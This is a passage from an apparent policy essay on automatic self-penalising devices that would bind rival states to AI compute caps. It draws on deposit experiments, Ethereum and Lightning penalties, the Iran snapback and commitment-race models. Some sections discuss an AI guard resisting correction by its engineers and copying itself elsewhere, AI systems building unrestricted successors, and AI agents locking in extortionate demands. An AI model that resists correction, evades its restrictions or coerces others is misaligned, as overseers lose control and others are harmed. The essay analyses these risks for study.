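Proof-carrying contracts would be most useful against false alarms. Suppose a learned model can request a power cut to A's data centre, but must supply a proof that at least two of three authenticated meters read above 100 megawatts. A forged intelligence report might lead the model to request a cut when A had not cheated, but the Airlock would not open the breakers without that proof. Another clause could keep power flowing to a hospital on the same supply line, whatever the model requested.

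The method does much less against missed breaches. When the agent supplies no proof, nothing happens, which is safe for a travel booking but defeats the purpose of a trigger. A model loyal to A could stay idle and never ask to cut the power, without breaking any clause. The Airlock has a control routine that runs without the agent, which is how it refunds the family when time runs out. Two states could put the penalty in that routine, but it would then have to detect a breach by itself, as it can with a deadline or a meter reading, and the learned model would have no part in the decision. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that an automatic remedy needs the same careful analysis as any other tool.

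A government is also much harder to confine than a software agent. The paper's guarantee depends on the agent having no way around the Airlock, but A has soldiers, companies and possibly secret data centres. The method could still help within a declared site, where the AI agents that schedule training runs could be required to prove that each new job would keep the load below the cap. That would prevent some breaches instead of punishing them, but only at that site.

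The proofs are also only as reliable as the meter readings, and if the Airlock runs in A's building, A could attack its hardware. Mutual inspection is therefore still necessary with a proof checker.

For judgements that no formula can express, such as whether a hotel suits a family, the contract appoints an "expert", which can be a particular learned model with a fixed set of instructions. The contract treats the expert's verdict as true. A treaty could appoint a model in the same way to decide whether an attack was a first strike. The Airlock could guarantee that the device followed the verdict, but not that the verdict was right. Ciliberto and colleagues warn that a hotel could write its description to win a good rating. A state could slant its evidence in the same way. They suggest testing the expert on borderline and deceptive cases, fixing in advance which evidence it sees, and limiting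 repeated attempts to get a better answer. These measures would help, but the two states would again be relying on tests of a model they cannot read.

### Dividing the work

The two states could give each part of the job to the simplest system that can do it.

| Task | Suitable system | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the load with the cap | Small verified program | The rule is a number |
| Checking signatures and counting the sensors that agree | Small verified program | Inspectors can check every case |
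| Running timers, locking the stake and cutting the power | Small verified program | It must work even if the model does nothing |
| Limiting what the model can do | Small verified program | The limits must hold even if the model is disloyal |
| Noticing a training run spread across many offices | Learned model | Nobody can list every form of evasion in advance |
| Judging whether a report is forged | Learned model, with human reviewers | It takes knowledge of the wider situation |
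| Deciding whether an attack was a first strike | Learned model, with human reviewers | The answer depends on purpose and context |

A mistake by the learned model does less harm if the model can only call for an inspection or start a short lock. The program could enforce that limit and destroy the stake, such as a data centre, only when the meters showed a clear breach or a panel confirmed one. The model could still watch for evasion, and the meters would keep running in case it missed something.

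A cap on electricity fits this arrangement well because the small program can enforce the central rule by itself. Under a ban on first strikes, the penalty would come fast enough only if the model could impose it without waiting for a panel. The audits and reviews of 2025 and 2026 do not come close to justifying that much trust between rivals.

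## Have automatic self-imposed penalties worked?

Nobody has tried a self-damaging device on two rival states, but players in experiments, computer operators, traders and governments have accepted penalties that resemble one. Some of these penalties have worked almost without exception for years, while others failed the first time someone had a strong reason to cheat.

### Deposits in the laboratory

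Economists have studied deposits as a way to pay for public goods, such as clean air, that benefit even those who contribute nothing. *Providing Public Goods Without Strong Sanctioning Institutions* (Gerber and Wichardt, 2007) sets out the basic scheme. Each player first decides whether to pay a deposit to a neutral holder. If everyone pays, those who then contribute their agreed share get their deposits back, and the rest lose theirs. If anyone declines to pay, the holder returns all the deposits and the players are free to contribute or not.

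Suppose four players have 20 each and agree to contribute 10. Each unit contributed pays all four players 0.4 each. If everyone contributes, each player ends with 26. A player who contributes nothing while the others contribute ends with 32, so cheating gains 6. If cheaters lose a deposit of more than 6, contributing is the better choice whatever the others do.

The refund rule solves the problem of who arms first, because no deposit is at risk until everyone has paid. Paying therefore cannot hurt a player, although the deal may still fail if two players decline, since neither can save it alone. The problem returns if the holder keeps a small fee even when the deal fails, because a player who expects someone else to decline will then decline too. For two states, the cost of building and inspecting the devices would act like that fee.

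The holder only has to keep forfeited deposits and never has to collect a fine from an unwilling state. Gerber and Wichardt suggest that the World Bank could hold the deposits. They also require the players to prove that they contributed. In the data-centre case, this would mean treating a missing meter reading as a breach unless the owner could prove that it had complied.

A deposit also ties up resources that its owner may need to keep the promise. In the example, a player with only 20 can promise at most 12.5, because a promise of that size requires a deposit of 7.5. The players can get around this by working in stages, if the holder returns the deposits after each stage so that the players can use them in the next. In the 2009 version, *Providing public goods in the absence of strong institutions*, each player gets the deposit back as soon as they contribute.

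Cherry and McEvoy (2013), in *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions*, tested a deposit scheme of this kind in the laboratory. When an agreement needed every player to join, the groups achieved nearly all the available gains. When it needed only some of the players, deposits helped far less and were sometimes disruptive. One likely reason is that a player can do better by staying out and letting the others contribute. A deal between two rivals resembles the first case because it needs both of them, but it might resemble the second if a third state could develop advanced AI outside the deal.

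### When the deposit is too small

*Efficiency in the trust game* (Bracht and Feltovich, 2007) reports the laboratory test closest to a self-damaging device. It paired an investor who had 2 units with an "allocator" who had none. If the investor put in the 2 units, they grew to 8, and the allocator could either split them equally or keep them all. Before the investor decided, the allocator could place some money in escrow, which would disappear only if the allocator kept everything. Keeping everything gained the allocator 4 more than splitting the money, so an escrow of 6 was enough to deter it and an escrow of 3 was not.

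The experiment had 288 participants, mostly British undergraduates, in 15 sessions. They first played five rounds without escrow. They then played ten rounds under one of five arrangements, with a new partner each round. One arrangement had no escrow. In two others, the allocator chose the escrow amount, either from 0 and 3 or from 0, 3 and 6. In the last two, a computer set the amount from the same options.

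When allocators could choose an escrow of 6, they nearly always did. Investors then usually invested, and the allocators split the money. Without escrow, or with too little, many investors still trusted their partners at first, but investment fell over the ten rounds and in some cases stopped. An escrow of 6 also worked when the computer imposed it, which suggests that the prospect of the loss mattered more than the allocator's willingness to risk it.

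At first, investors put more trust in an escrow of 3 when it was the most the allocator could offer, apparently because they took it as a sign of good intentions. The allocators' later choices did not justify the extra trust, and investors eventually stopped giving it. Quek's survey suggested that a small stake might create no trust at all, but here a small stake created undeserved trust. That is worse for a state that would have only one chance to learn from its mistake.

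### Raising the stake step by step

Players can also build up their stakes gradually. *Fostering cooperation through the enhancement of own vulnerability* (2013) describes a prisoner's dilemma in which players could make themselves easier for the other player to punish. Depending on the version of the game, they set their vulnerability in a single step or raised it in small steps, each of which they could make conditional on what the other player had done. Participants learned to cooperate only when they had one of these options. Cooperation was higher in the gradual version, where players who wanted to cooperate also made themselves more vulnerable.

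This supports connecting data centres to the device one at a time. However, the other player imposed the punishment, so the experiment does not show how people would respond to a penalty that their partner could neither order nor withhold.

A gradual deposit can also help with a treaty that has an end date. In the final year of a ten-year cap, neither state has any future cooperation to lose, so both would breach. Expecting this, they have no reason to comply in the ninth year either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2026), in *Refundable Deposits*, show that a series of small payments, returned at the end if nobody has cheated, can prevent this collapse.

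With the payoffs from the earlier game, a state gains 2 by breaching the agreement in the final year. If each state pays in 0.25 a year for the first nine years, it has 2.25 at stake by then. A smaller stake is enough in the early years, because a state that cheated would also lose the benefit of later cooperation. Salizzoni and colleagues find that in the prisoner's dilemma the final stake must be at least as large as the temptation in the last round, however patient the players are.

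Money paid in later can earn a return elsewhere first, so the cheapest schedule leaves most payments until near the end. But then a state that wants to withdraw early has little to lose, so negotiators worried about an early exit would want larger payments at the start, even though they cost more.

The mathematics assumes that everyone sees every breach and that the holder follows the refund rule. The scheme, in the paper's words, "relocates the commitment requirement rather than removing it". That is easy to accept in a laboratory, where the experimenter holds the money, but two great powers would have to find a holder that neither could bribe, threaten or invade.

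### When nobody can tell who cheated

Taking a player's deposit requires evidence against that player, but sometimes only the overall result is clear. *Cooperation through collective punishment and participation* (2023) describes an experiment in which players received unreliable signals about each other's contributions to a public good but saw the total exactly. They could commit to a punishment for the whole group if cooperation fell short of a target. This produced more cooperation than punishing individuals or having no punishment.

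Rivals could use the same idea for breaches that are hard to trace. For example, if a banned type of AI-designed malware appeared on the internet, both states' devices could lock some assets, so the states would not have to agree on who released it. But a state with less to lose could release the malware on purpose, and both states would be penalized if a criminal group released it.

### Ethereum's deposits

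The largest working system of automatic deposits belongs to Ethereum, a public computer network that keeps a shared record of payments and contracts. No central office decides which version of the record is correct. That job falls to validators, which are computers whose operators have each put up a deposit. An operator who helped to create two conflicting records could spend the same money twice, so the network's software destroys part of the deposit when a validator supports both. It works like this:

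1. An operator deposits at least 32 ether, the network's currency, and starts a validator.
2. The validator uses a secret key to sign a message each time it proposes or approves an addition to the record.
3. If it signs two messages that contradict each other, the pair of signatures proves the breach.
4. Another validator adds the pair to the shared record, for a small reward, and the computers on the network check the signatures.
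5. The software expels the offender and takes part of its deposit.

Nobody has to interpret a rule or consider a defence. The penalty also comes in two parts, which limits the harm from honest mistakes. Since an upgrade in May 2025, the software has immediately taken 1/4,096 of the deposit, or about 0.008 ether out of 32. Before that, it took a full ether. About 18 days later comes a second penalty, which depends on how many other validators broke the rule at around the same time. If *s* is their share of all the deposits in the network, each offender loses

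3*s* of its deposit, up to the whole of it.

An operator who makes a mistake alone loses almost nothing from this second penalty. If validators with 1% of all deposits break the rule together, each loses 3% of its deposit, or nearly 1 ether. If validators with a third of all deposits do so, which is roughly what a serious attack would take, each loses its whole deposit. A self-damaging device could likewise scale its penalty to the number of sites that exceeded their limits at once.

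By September 2025, the software had penalised only about 500 of the more than one million validators that had taken part since late 2020. Operators' mistakes caused nearly all known cases. Typically, an operator moved a validator to a new machine without properly shutting down the old one, and both machines then signed messages with the same key. In one incident in September 2025, 39 validators lost part of their deposits after such errors.

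The validators had broken the rule, so these were not strictly false alarms, but their owners had not meant to attack anyone. An automatic trigger penalizes accidental and deliberate breaches alike, so it would also penalize a state that exceeded a power cap through a software fault. The low number of deliberate breaches is encouraging, but it does not prove that the deposits prevented them, because most operators also own the network's currency and want the network to succeed.

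### A breach worth more than the deposit

Sun, Stephenson and colleagues distinguish two ways to make software commitments reliable in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (2023). Cryptography can prove that a program ran as promised, or a system can watch for breaches and punish them. Most working systems rely on punishment because proofs take a lot of computation. In 2023, proof methods could handle neural networks about the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, but made them 10–20 times slower to run.

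Sun and colleagues warn that punishment is inadequate when a rare breach can bring an enormous gain, and they mention a $20 million loss from this kind of imbalance. In April 2023, for example, a validator tricked other software into revealing the details of pending trades, then signed a second, conflicting block of transactions that exploited them and took more than $20 million from automated traders. The validator's whole deposit was worth less than $60,000 at the time, and the network destroyed only a small part of it.

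The penalty took effect as designed but did not deter the attack, because the gain was more than 300 times the maximum loss. In 2024, American prosecutors charged two brothers with fraud over the attack, and a jury failed to reach a verdict in 2025. Traders on Ethereum can go to court when a deposit is too small to deter an attack, but a state would have no such recourse once its rival had gained a decisive advantage.

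Sun and colleagues also point out that validators can profit from their position, because they may see other people's transactions first and can choose the order in which those transactions take effect. The people who run the network may therefore have interests of their own, even though neither party to a contract controls it.

### Penalties between two parties

The Lightning network, which handles small Bitcoin payments, has a penalty that works between two parties. Suppose Alice and Bob each put 5 units into a joint account. They can then pay each other as often as they like by signing new versions of the balance, and only the last version has to go on Bitcoin's public record. After Alice has paid Bob 4, the balance is 1 for her and 9 for him. But Alice still has the old version that gives her 5, and she might try to publish it.

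To prevent this, each gives the other a secret key whenever they replace an old version. If Alice publishes the old balance, she has to wait, usually between a day and two weeks, before she can withdraw her money. During that time, Bob can use the key to send a penalty transaction that gives him all 10 units.

Alice gains 4 if Bob doesn't notice her cheating and loses 1 if he does, so cheating pays if he has more than a 20% chance of missing it. If she has only 0.1 left, it pays when that chance is above 2%. The less she has in the account, the less the penalty can deter her. Lightning therefore normally requires each side to keep a small reserve, often 1% of the total, and Bob can hire a service to watch the record while he is offline. Two states would need similar rules to keep the stake from shrinking as the temptation to cheat grew.

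Honest users can also trigger the penalty. If Alice's computer fails and she restores an old backup, her software may publish an outdated balance by mistake, and Bob can take everything. Unlike the device, Lightning requires the victim to act and gives the victim the stake. It works because publishing the old balance proves the breach and because Bitcoin enforces the penalty without needing Alice's cooperation.

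Proof is harder when the deal concerns something outside the computer. Some escrow contracts on Ethereum try to avoid the need for proof by making both sides pay a deposit. In a simple version, a seller offers goods for 100 that cost the seller 60 and are worth 140 to the buyer. Each side locks up 200, and the buyer's 200 includes the price. The contract holds all 400 until the buyer confirms that the goods have arrived, then returns 100 to the buyer and sends 300 to the seller.

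| What happens | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Seller sends the goods, buyer confirms | 40 | 40 |
| Seller sends the goods, buyer never confirms | −260 | −60 |
| Seller sends nothing, buyer never confirms | −200 | −200 |
| Seller sends nothing, buyer confirms anyway | 100 | −100 |

The contract gives a buyer who has received the goods a good reason to confirm, but it doesn't reliably give the seller a good reason to send them. If the seller sends nothing and the buyer refuses to confirm, both lose 200. The buyer can get 100 back by confirming falsely, and a seller who expects this makes 100 by sending nothing, compared with 40 from an honest sale.

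The deterrent therefore depends on the buyer being angry enough to give up another 100. Many people would be, but the commitment problem remains because the contract gives the buyer a threat that the buyer may not want to carry out. The same weakness would appear if two states locked up their assets until both declared themselves satisfied. A state that had already suffered a breach might prefer to declare itself satisfied and recover what it could.

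The problem disappears if the contract can check delivery itself. When the goods are a digital file, the parties can agree on its hash in advance. The contract can then compare the hashes, take the deposit of a seller who fails to deliver the right file, and refund the buyer. To check compliance with a cap on computing power, the contract would need readings from an authenticated meter.

### Hostages and pledged towns

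Long before computers, states backed agreements by putting something of their own at risk. After King John II of France lost the Battle of Poitiers, the English released him in 1360 in return for a large ransom, and held several French nobles as hostages until he paid it. His son Louis, one of the hostages, broke his word and left in 1363. John went back to captivity in London, where he died in 1364. He apparently felt bound by his honour, which influenced him more than the hostage arrangement influenced Louis.

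Francis I of France behaved differently. The emperor Charles V captured him in 1525 and freed him the following year, after Francis promised to give up Burgundy and handed over his two eldest sons as security. Once free, Francis refused to surrender Burgundy and joined an alliance against Charles. Charles held the boys prisoner in Spain for about four years but never killed them. He eventually returned them for a huge ransom and dropped his immediate demand for Burgundy. Francis suffered a real penalty for breaking his promise, but he kept Burgundy.

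Hostages worked better when the promise was specific and there was little temptation to break it. Under a 1748 peace treaty, Britain sent two noblemen to France as hostages until it returned the fortress of Louisbourg, in what is now Canada. Britain returned the fortress in 1749 and the two men went home. Everyone could see whether France had Louisbourg back, and keeping the fortress would have reopened a war that Britain wanted to end.

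Pledged territory gave the other side something useful to hold. In 1585 the Dutch let English troops occupy Flushing and Brill as security for the cost of English help against Spain. England returned the towns in 1616 after accepting less than half of what the Dutch owed. Christian I of Denmark and Norway pledged Orkney and Shetland to Scotland in 1468 and 1469 as security for his daughter's dowry, which he never paid. His successors tried to redeem the islands, but the Scots did not want to give them up.

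In all these cases, a ruler had to decide whether to carry out the penalty, and the other party to the deal usually held the stake. The Scottish case fits Williamson's warning about hostages that their holder values. A device that destroyed the stake automatically would avoid both problems. But it would also have killed the sons of Francis I, which shows why rulers might hesitate to accept one.

### The sanctions on Iran

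The best-known automatic penalty in a modern arms-control deal is the "snapback" of United Nations sanctions on Iran. In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme, and the Security Council lifted its sanctions in Resolution 2231. Western governments feared that Russia or China would veto any attempt to restore the sanctions if Iran cheated, so the resolution allowed a participant in the deal to trigger their return by notifying the Council that Iran was seriously failing to comply. The sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote.

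The rule itself worked. France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received only four of the nine votes it needed. The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September, New York time, without a further decision by the Council.

The penalty worked much less well as a way to hold Iran to the deal. The United States had left the agreement and restored its own sanctions in 2018. Iran began to exceed the limits openly in 2019, and it later enriched uranium to 60%, compared with the 3.67% that the deal allowed. The penalty was automatic only once somebody chose to start it, and the three European governments waited another six years to do so, partly because they hoped for a negotiated solution. They acted about seven weeks before their right to do so expired, after Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian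 nuclear sites.

A complaint from a participant was also enough to trigger the snapback, with no independent test of whether a breach had occurred. This led to a dispute in 2020, when the United States tried to use the snapback against Iran. Thirteen of the other fourteen Security Council members rejected the attempt, arguing that a state that had left the deal could not invoke its penalties.

 

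Iran could also argue in 2025 that it had exceeded the limits only because the United States had broken the deal first. Russia and China accepted much of this argument and refused to recognise the restored sanctions. The sanctions returned automatically in law, but each government still had to decide whether to stop trading with Iran.

The snapback differs from a self-damaging device in most other ways too. Iran did not put up the stake, other countries imposed the penalty, and the United States faced no comparable penalty when it withdrew. A self-damaging device could still use the snapback's reversed default.

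### Taiwan and the broken nest

The proposal whose equipment most resembles the device's has a different purpose. In 2021 Jared McKinney and Peter Harris argued in *Broken Nest*, an article in the US Army War College's journal *Parameters*, that Taiwan should threaten to destroy its own chip plants if China invaded. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and China depends on them. They recognised that Beijing might doubt the threat, and suggested an automatic mechanism that would carry it out once an invasion was confirmed.

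Under Broken Nest, Taiwan would harm itself in response to China's actions, not its own breach. The plan is therefore a deterrent threat and gives Taiwan no reason to keep a promise. China would neither agree to it nor accept a matching penalty.

Critics doubt that threatening to destroy Taiwan's chip plants would deter China. Beijing's claim to Taiwan is much older than the chip industry, and a government willing to fight a war over the island might also accept losing the plants. Taiwanese officials have also rejected the idea. Chen Ming-tong, then head of Taiwan's National Security Bureau, said in 2022 that destroying the plants was unnecessary because they could not make advanced chips without foreign equipment and materials. In 2023 the defence minister, Chiu Kuo-cheng, said that the armed forces would not tolerate anyone blowing up the plants.

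Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-making machines, could remotely disable its machines in Taiwan. This suggests that shutting down a very valuable site without explosives is practical. But a remote switch that people control is not an automatic commitment, and nobody has publicly shown that Taiwan has linked such a switch to an automatic trigger.

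### What the working cases have in common

The penalties with the best records share three features: a machine can prove the breach, the owner gives up control of the stake in advance, and the penalty runs on a platform that neither party controls.

| Case | Can a machine prove the breach? | Does the owner give up the stake in advance? | Is the platform outside both parties' control? |
|---|---|---|---|
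| Laboratory deposits | Yes | Yes | Yes, the experimenter runs it |
| Ethereum | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lightning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two-deposit escrow for physical goods | No | Yes | Yes |
| Treaty hostages | No | Yes | No, usually the other party holds them |
| Sanctions on Iran | No | No | Partly, through the Security Council |
| Broken Nest | Perhaps | No | No |

Ethereum and Lightning have all three features because the promise, the breach and the stake are all entries in the same digital record, so the software that detects the breach can also take the money. This arrangement is hard to copy. Sun and colleagues point out that even a perfectly credible commitment can go wrong if its inputs do not reflect the true state of the world. A data centre's electricity use has to enter the record through a meter, and a contract on Ethereum could not detect tampering with that meter.

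The 100-megawatt device has the first feature only as long as its meters are accurate, and the second only if inspection has ruled out an override. It lacks the third because the controller, breakers and chips are all on the owner's territory. Two states could make the arrangement more like the cases that worked by keeping the chips in a third country, or by using chips that need regular approval from both sides. They could also deposit money with a neutral holder.

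The attack of April 2023 showed that even all three features together do not prevent a breach if the gain from it is large enough. Most of the successful cases also involve many small deals, so designers can learn from mistakes that cost a few people a little money. Ethereum's developers reduced the first penalty after more than four years of experience with it. Two rival states would have to get such experience from minor promises with small stakes.

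## Can the device be escaped or misused?

Practice with small stakes would not show how a state behaves once it badly wants to get out of a deal. Without fooling the meters, such a state could outgrow the device, disable it, or pay its rival to help stop the damage. It could also use the same equipment to force concessions from others.

### Outgrowing the device

Suppose state A connects two of its ten data centres to a device, which puts a fifth of its computing power at stake. The deal caps only A's military programme, and new civilian sites double A's total capacity every year. After three years, A has kept the deal, but the two connected sites make up only 2.5% of its capacity, so the device can do A very little damage.

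Patell and Guest describe a more deliberate form of escape, which they call the succession problem. An AI system that refuses to help attack a rival might still help its developers build a successor that doesn't refuse. Automatic degradation has the same weakness, because a state could train new AI systems that no trigger covers. A breach would still shut down the old systems, but the state would no longer need them.

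The two states could deal with ordinary growth by making the stake a fixed share, so that A has to connect one in every five new data centres. That would not cover systems that A hides, for which Patell and Guest suggest a much more speculative remedy, in which building AI systems outside the device would set it off. A would then risk its stake while it still needed the old sites.

How well this works depends on the chance of catching A in time. In the earlier example of a breach worth 50, cheating gained a state 47, and a stake of about 55 was enough to deter it. If A starts a secret programme and it succeeds, A gains 47 and no longer cares about the stake, but if inspectors find it first, A loses 55. On average, A gains by trying if the chance of discovery is below about 46%. If that chance is only 30%, which is plausible when inspectors have to search a whole country, the stake has to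 be about 110 to deter A.

The wider rule also makes the device more dangerous to own. A company might train a large model without the government's knowledge, and A would then lose its data centres. A narrower rule, such as a ban on unregistered sites above 20 megawatts, would avoid some of these cases but would still allow many small unregistered sites.

If AI systems design their own successors, each one could help build the next only if the next carries the same restriction. Patell and Guest expect this to be extremely hard, since developers cannot yet reliably steer even one generation. If each generation had a 95% chance of passing the restriction on, the restriction would have about a 60% chance of surviving ten generations.

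A could also switch the device off. Seals and cameras would alert B, but the disabled device could no longer penalize A. The penalty for switching it off would have to come from somewhere else, such as chips that stop working without regular approval from both states.

### Paying to stop the damage

Even if the device would destroy a cheating state's stake, that state may be able to buy its release, as Schelling's house buyer could. This is possible if the two states can stop the device together, for example because any change to it requires a key from each state.

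Suppose A has broken the deal and is about to lose a stake of 55. If destroying the stake brings B no benefit, both do better if A pays B to turn B's key and stop the destruction. If they split the saving evenly, A pays 27.5. A can foresee this before it cheats. With the earlier error rates of 90% and 5%, cheating raises A's expected payments by only about 23, much less than the 47 it gains. The stake would have to be about 111 to deter A. B could also charge A for stopping a false alarm, which gives B a reason to cause one.

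However, B may have good reasons to refuse a side payment. If the stake is the military AI that A is using to exploit its breach, B would probably rather see it destroyed. Side payments are a greater danger when the stake is something like a payment system or historical artefacts, because destroying these does little to protect B.

Some economists treat this kind of renegotiation as a basic limit on threats. In *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, Pei (2025) looks for agreements that survive renegotiation, assuming that players cannot credibly promise to destroy much of what they are dividing just to give each other incentives. But players in Pei's model can renegotiate only before they commit, and a player who has committed cannot back down. A self-damaging device therefore avoids this problem only if the two states cannot stop it.

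*Stipulated Damages as a Rent-Extraction Mechanism* (Landeo and Spier, 2015) reports an experiment on how renegotiation affects a penalty. A seller and a buyer could sign a contract under which the buyer owed damages for switching to a cheaper newcomer. Large damages should force the newcomer to cut its price, so that most of the newcomer's profit goes to the seller. But if the seller can revise the contract, the newcomer can name a high price and wait for the seller to lower the damages, because the seller earns more from small damages than from large ones that prevent the switch.

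As the theory predicted, sellers who could renegotiate proposed the lowest damages more often. But they still took some of the newcomers' profit, apparently because newcomers kept their prices down for fear of offending the buyer. The possibility of renegotiation weakened the penalty but did not make it useless. A government might likewise refuse a payment out of anger, but its rival could not count on that when deciding whether to cheat.

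### A device that nobody can correct

The states could prevent renegotiation by making the device impossible to stop, but then they could not stop it when it was wrong. Suppose a meter's readings drift upward by 1 megawatt a month at a site that uses 90 megawatts under a cap of 100. A's engineers can see that the device will fire within a year, but opening the cabinet to replace the meter would look like tampering.

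If the repair needs B's key, B can delay or ask for a concession. A would accept almost any demand worth less than the site to avoid losing it. The states could agree in advance that a neutral engineer will make routine repairs if B doesn't respond within a week. Each exception makes the device safer, but also gives A a procedure it could abuse.

The problem is worse if an AI system guards the device. Patell and Guest point out that many researchers think people must be able to change an AI system's goals to prevent accidents. A system that protects the deal from its owner would have to resist some changes to its goals. If it had misunderstood the treaty, it might treat engineers trying to correct it as cheats. Soldiers can break into a cabinet that holds a simple controller, but they might not be able to stop an AI system that ran the state's networks and could copy itself elsewhere.

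Keeping an override doesn't guarantee that people will use it well. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes an automated American missile defence system that shot down a British plane during the Iraq war in 2003, killing both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it. An override of this kind can weaken a commitment without adding much safety.

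A device can also work perfectly but enforce a deal that no longer makes sense. For example, a cap in megawatts allows ten times as much computation once chips become ten times as efficient. Two keys let the states change the terms if both want to, but not if only one does. Arms-control treaties usually let a party withdraw after giving notice, and a device could similarly switch itself off six months after its owner gives notice. That would reassure B only if A needed much longer than six months to gain a decisive advantage.

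### From promises to threats

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), an essay about deals made before AI transforms the world, proposes two uses for AI systems that bind their owners. The first is the self-damaging device, with mutual inspection, and the second is automatic retaliation against a rival that cheats, even when it no longer serves any purpose.

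Even a device that harms only its owner can put pressure on a rival. Suppose A and B are negotiating over a stretch of seabed, and A connects its data centres to a device that destroys them if A accepts less than 80% of the seabed. A has made the same move as Schelling's house buyer. B can now settle for 20% or have no deal.

Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) show in *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* how automation can turn an empty threat into successful extortion. One player has a coin and can hand it over or keep it. The other can then start a nuclear war that destroys both. Nobody would start a war over a coin, so the first player keeps it. But if the second player can first install a program that starts the war unless the first player gives up the coin, the first player hands it over and the program never has to start the war.

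They also examined two escrow contracts that hold a payment until a buyer confirms delivery. In one, the seller could install a program that forced the buyer to dispute the delivery of goods that had arrived, so that the buyer lost a deposit. The other contract was immune to this attack. Two states could test a draft agreement in the same way, by checking whether either would gain from adding a binding program of its own. Landis and Schwartzbach show that a computer can do this check efficiently for two players who see every move, but that the check becomes very hard in general. Real negotiations between states involve many hidden moves.

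Patell and Guest warn that if the United States could bind itself, adversaries might press it to accept unreasonable terms. A government has some protection against demands for a concession if it can truthfully say it has no way to guarantee one.

### Commitment races

If the first party to commit gets its way, every party has a reason to race to commit. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how agents who care only about consequences can fall into such a race. These agents threaten anyone they expect to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves, so each wants to bind itself before the other does.

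The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between powerful AI systems, gives an example in which two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. Verifying a commitment takes time, so both may lock in their demands, which total 120%, before either sees what the other has done.

An example shows why they might take that risk. Suppose the resource is worth 100, and two states will split it evenly if neither locks in a demand. If only one locks in a demand for 60, the other sees this and settles for 40. If both lock in 60, they fight and each loses 20. A state does better on average by locking in if the chance that its rival has already done so unseen is less than one in seven. That chance is lowest at the start, so each state does best to lock in immediately, which leads to a fight if both do it.

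Having each side drop its demand if it discovers that the other's is incompatible may not work. The Center on Long-Term Risk explains that a rival that knows a demand is revocable can demand more and wait for the other side to retreat, so each side may prefer a commitment that it cannot revoke.

DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, sets out the group's model in more detail. Two AI agents, Alice and Bob, go through these stages:

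1. Before bargaining, each can restrict how it will bargain later. For example, Alice might commit never to accept less than half.
2. Each can also open or close the channels through which it learns about the other's commitments, or spend time thinking and developing new ways to commit.
3. Bargaining begins once each knows the final program that the other will follow. A program can respond to the other program as well as to the situation.
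4. The programs announce their demands and what each will do if the talks fail. If the demands are compatible, the agents split the resource. If both lock in incompatible demands, each carries out its fallback, which may be to fight.

Alice can defend herself by refusing to receive information about Bob's commitments. Bob gains from a harsh commitment only if Alice learns of it and gives way. If she can show him that she won't look until she has made her own commitment, he has less reason to make a harsh one. But Bob can do the same, and then neither will know beforehand that their commitments conflict.

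DiGiovanni's model allows for the mistakes that make a race dangerous, because it does not assume that the agents will reach an equilibrium. It does assume that every commitment is fully credible, that neither side has private information and that only two agents interact. Governments would commit more slowly and visibly than software, and they would have to consider how other countries might react to extortion. The model therefore fits negotiations between AI systems better than a treaty between two governments.

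Pei's model gives some reason to think that repeated bargaining can restrain demands. Two players bargain over a prize in every round, and each can pay a small cost to commit to a share. If their demands are incompatible, the prize is lost. If there is only one round, neither player commits to less than the whole prize. But if each division sets a precedent for the next, patient players can settle into each demanding half almost every time. This is only one possible outcome, and it requires many rounds, while a dispute over a decisive advantage might happen only once.

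### Why a victim might refuse to look

*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* argues, more hopefully, that cooperative commitments should be much easier to make credible than extortion. Leskelä points out that proving a commitment usually takes work by both sides. A partner in a beneficial deal will gladly do its share, but the target of a threat has no reason to help make it believable. Similarly, a kidnapper can't hire a lawyer to write an enforceable contract that commits him to killing the hostages if nobody pays.

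When a device needs mutual inspection, B would have to send engineers to confirm that A's data centres will shut down if A accepts less than 80% of the seabed. B can refuse. If A expects B to refuse, A gains little by building the device and takes on the risk of a false alarm.

Leskelä makes an exception for simple mechanisms, which suit destructive threats because outsiders can understand them with little help. This is a problem for self-damaging devices, because simplicity also makes a device meant for honest use easy to inspect. B's engineers would also have learned how A's controller works while checking it for an earlier treaty, so A could build another that B already understood. B might still doubt that A had connected it to anything valuable, but a threat can work even if B considers it only fairly likely to be real.

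### Deals at other people's expense

A device could satisfy both governments and still harm the people they govern. Two rulers could agree, for example, that each one's device will fire if its country shelters the other's exiled opponents. A later government that protected those exiles would lose its data centres. Mutual inspection would not prevent this, because inspectors check whether the device carries out the agreed terms, not whether the terms are fair.

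Countries outside the agreement can lose too. In Landeo and Spier's example, a newcomer that can make a product for 100 could sell it for 1,300 and earn 1,200. If the buyer owes the established seller 1,000 for switching, the newcomer has to cut its price to 200 and earns only 100. A newcomer with costs of 600 cannot compete, even though the established seller's costs are 1,300. Two leading states could harm a third in a similar way by staking their data centres on a promise not to buy its chips.

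The greatest danger may be a bad settlement that lasts. Forethought's essay considers a United States and a China that each have an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units of future resources and the loser 1. If each state values every tenfold increase equally, it would value this gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units. Both would therefore do far better by agreeing to take 5,000 each. Once each state has the 100 units it would need to accept a deal, 98% of the resources are left to divide. If one state becomes 99% sure to win, that share falls to about 9%.

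The calculation favours an early deal, but it also shows how little a frightened state might accept. Either state would do better to sign for 2% than to gamble, and a device could hold it to those terms long after circumstances had changed. The example also leaves out others who might have a claim to the resources. Forethought compares early deals to Russia's privatisation in the 1990s, when most citizens sold their vouchers for shares of national wealth almost immediately and for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich.

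### Expiry dates and limits on terms

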